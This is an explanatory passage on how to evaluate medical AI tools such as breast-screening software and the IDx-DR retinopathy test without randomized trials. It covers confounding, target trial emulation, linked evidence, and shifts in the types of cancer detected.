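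Weighting can correct only for factors the researchers recorded. By a standard formula, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole 17.6% difference if it was associated with both AI use and cancer detection, each with a risk ratio of about 1.6. Nobody has identified such a factor. If radiologists switched to the old viewer whenever they saw an obvious tumour, the study would underestimate the benefit of AI.

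The researchers also tested their method with a placebo in place of the AI. The apparent effect was 0.8%, close to the expected zero, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still explain a good part of the increase.

The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 of its alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted difference between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That claim may be too strong, since the other radiologist could have flagged some of them, but the alerts very likely made some difference.

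PRAIM doesn't yet show whether women benefited. About 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women was in situ, which raises the problem of overdiagnosis, and the researchers are still waiting for data on interval cancers. The company also updated its AI models three times during the study, so the result is an average across versions.

### Before and after in Denmark

A Danish study compared women screened before and after AI was introduced. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while the radiologists' workload fell by 33.5%.

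| | MASAI | PRAIM | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decided whether AI was used | Chance | Radiologists' choice | Date of screening |
| Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 (adjusted) | 7.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 (adjusted) | 8.2 |
| Relative increase | 29% | 17.6% | 17% |
| Change in false alarms | False positives up 1% | Recalls down 2.5% | False positives down 32% |

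The Danish radiologists couldn't choose easy exams for the AI, as some radiologists in PRAIM did. But anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the women who attended or the radiologists on duty, could have affected the results. The fall in false positives, from 2.39% to 1.63%, deserves particular caution because MASAI found none. The increase in detection is more credible because three studies with different weaknesses all found one.

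### Imitating the trial that nobody ran

Researchers can avoid some mistakes by first writing down the randomized trial they would like to run, then imitating it with existing records. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins call this target trial emulation. The plan specifies which patients are eligible, which two policies to compare, when follow-up starts, and which outcome to measure.

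The start of follow-up is easy to get wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its alerts for high-risk patients save lives, so it compares patients whose doctor opened the alert with patients whose doctor didn't. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die on the first day, before anyone has opened an alert. Doctors then open the alerts for half of the other 900, and 10% of each half die later. In total, 45 of the 450 patients with an opened alert died (10%), compared with 145 of the 550 without one (26%). The alerts look very effective even though they did nothing, because a patient had to survive the first day to count as having an opened alert.

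Both a trial and an emulation of it would start follow-up for everyone when the software issued the alert. The emulation might compare wards that already had the system with wards still waiting for it, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

Emulating a trial with existing records removes errors of study design, but not differences between patients that nobody recorded. An American project that emulated 32 drug trials with insurance records reported in 2023 that its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the actual trials, and that they agreed better when the records allowed it to imitate the trial closely. AI tools may be harder to study this way because hospital records often don't show whether a clinician saw the tool's output.

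*AI as an intervention* recommends a related method for comparing models before a trial. Researchers look for past cases in which doctors happened to do what the model would have advised, and use them to estimate how patients would fare if doctors followed its advice. The same problem arises if those patients were healthier to begin with.

### Joining a test's accuracy to treatment trials

When researchers already know from trials that treating a disease works, they can combine those results with a new tool's accuracy, an approach called linked evidence.

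IDx-DR, an eye test for people with diabetes, is a good candidate for justification without a randomized trial. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist reading them. According to Sánchez, a study of 900 people found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance with the FDA. The FDA authorized the test in 2018 without a randomized trial showing that it preserved patients' sight.

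The case for the test is still fairly strong. Trials in the 1970s and 1980s had shown that laser treatment greatly reduces severe vision loss in advanced retinopathy. The specialists who checked the software's answers graded the disease on a scale developed for those trials, so "retinopathy" meant much the same thing in the trials and in the check. The case is weaker for patients with moderate disease, whom the test also flags, because many of them need closer monitoring rather than immediate treatment.

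The benefit also depends on what the test replaces. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs a specialist, and specialist care saves the sight of 1 in 20 of them. These numbers and the attendance figures below are invented.

| Screening arrangement | People with retinopathy who see a specialist | People whose sight is saved |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of everyone sees a specialist | 400 | 20 |
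| Everyone has the AI test, and 80% of those flagged see a specialist | 698 | 35 |
| Everyone sees a specialist | 1,000 | 50 |

At the same accuracy, the test is valuable where few people see a specialist but harmful where it replaces a specialist everyone already sees. A hospital therefore needs local evidence on specialist attendance as well as the test's accuracy. Published studies may not provide this evidence. *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, a 2021 review, reports that more than 20 health care institutions were using IDx-DR, but its search found only one published result.

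### When the tool finds a different kind of disease

In 2006, Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes explained when accuracy is enough to justify a new test without a randomized trial. If the new test finds the same cases as the old one but is safer, cheaper or raises fewer false alarms, doctors can expect treatment to work as before. If it finds extra cases, the earlier treatment trials apply only if those patients would respond as the trial patients did. Patients with milder disease may benefit less from treatment, or not at all.

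Breast screening often does not meet this condition. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, Transpara found about 15 more of the 115 cancers than the average radiologist. Nearly all of the difference was in luminal A-like cancers, the invasive type with the better prognosis, of which Transpara found 53 of 59 and the average radiologist found 40. Among the 40 invasive cancers of other types, Transpara found 35 and the average radiologist found 36.

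Multiplying the 15 extra cancers by the average benefit of treating breast cancer would therefore probably exaggerate the gain. Replacing a radiologist with the software could also mean missing some dangerous cancers and detecting less dangerous ones instead. Four of the 13 cancers that Transpara missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, though these numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

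PRAIM also found a different mix of cancers with AI. After adjustment, detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, while detection of grade 3 invasive cancers, the most abnormal-looking kind, fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. The fall may be due to chance, because its confidence interval nearly reached zero and PRAIM compared many kinds of cancer. But it is a good reason to wait for the interval cancer results before concluding that women benefit.

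### Does mechanism matter more without randomization?

Evidence of mechanism matters more without randomization, because more non-causal explanations remain possible. Supporters of EBM+ would ask for such evidence even from a randomized trial. In PRAIM, the most useful evidence of this kind concerns the care pathway. The 204 cancers diagnosed after radiologists accepted an alert make it much harder to attribute the whole increase to how radiologists chose their exams. The Danish detection rates alone don't show which cancers the software helped to find.

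But evidence of a pathway can't establish the size of the effect. We can be fairly confident that the safety net helped radiologists find some cancers and still not know whether AI raised detection by 5% or 25%.

A hospital can check a model's accuracy directly, so knowing what happens inside the model is less important for accuracy. Kwong and colleagues found and corrected their model's failure without learning which features of the kidney it used. But what the model responds to can matter a great deal for linked evidence, because it affects which patients the model adds to those already treated.

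Lehnen and colleagues provide a partial example. Transpara found 33 of 36 cancers that appeared as architectural distortions, places where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, while the average radiologist found 24. All nine invasive cancers that only Transpara found were luminal A-like, a type that tends to grow slowly, and most of them appeared as distortions. If doctors had known beforehand that Transpara was much better than radiologists at finding distortions, they could have suspected that many of the extra cancers it found would be slow-growing, and asked for evidence that finding them earlier helps.
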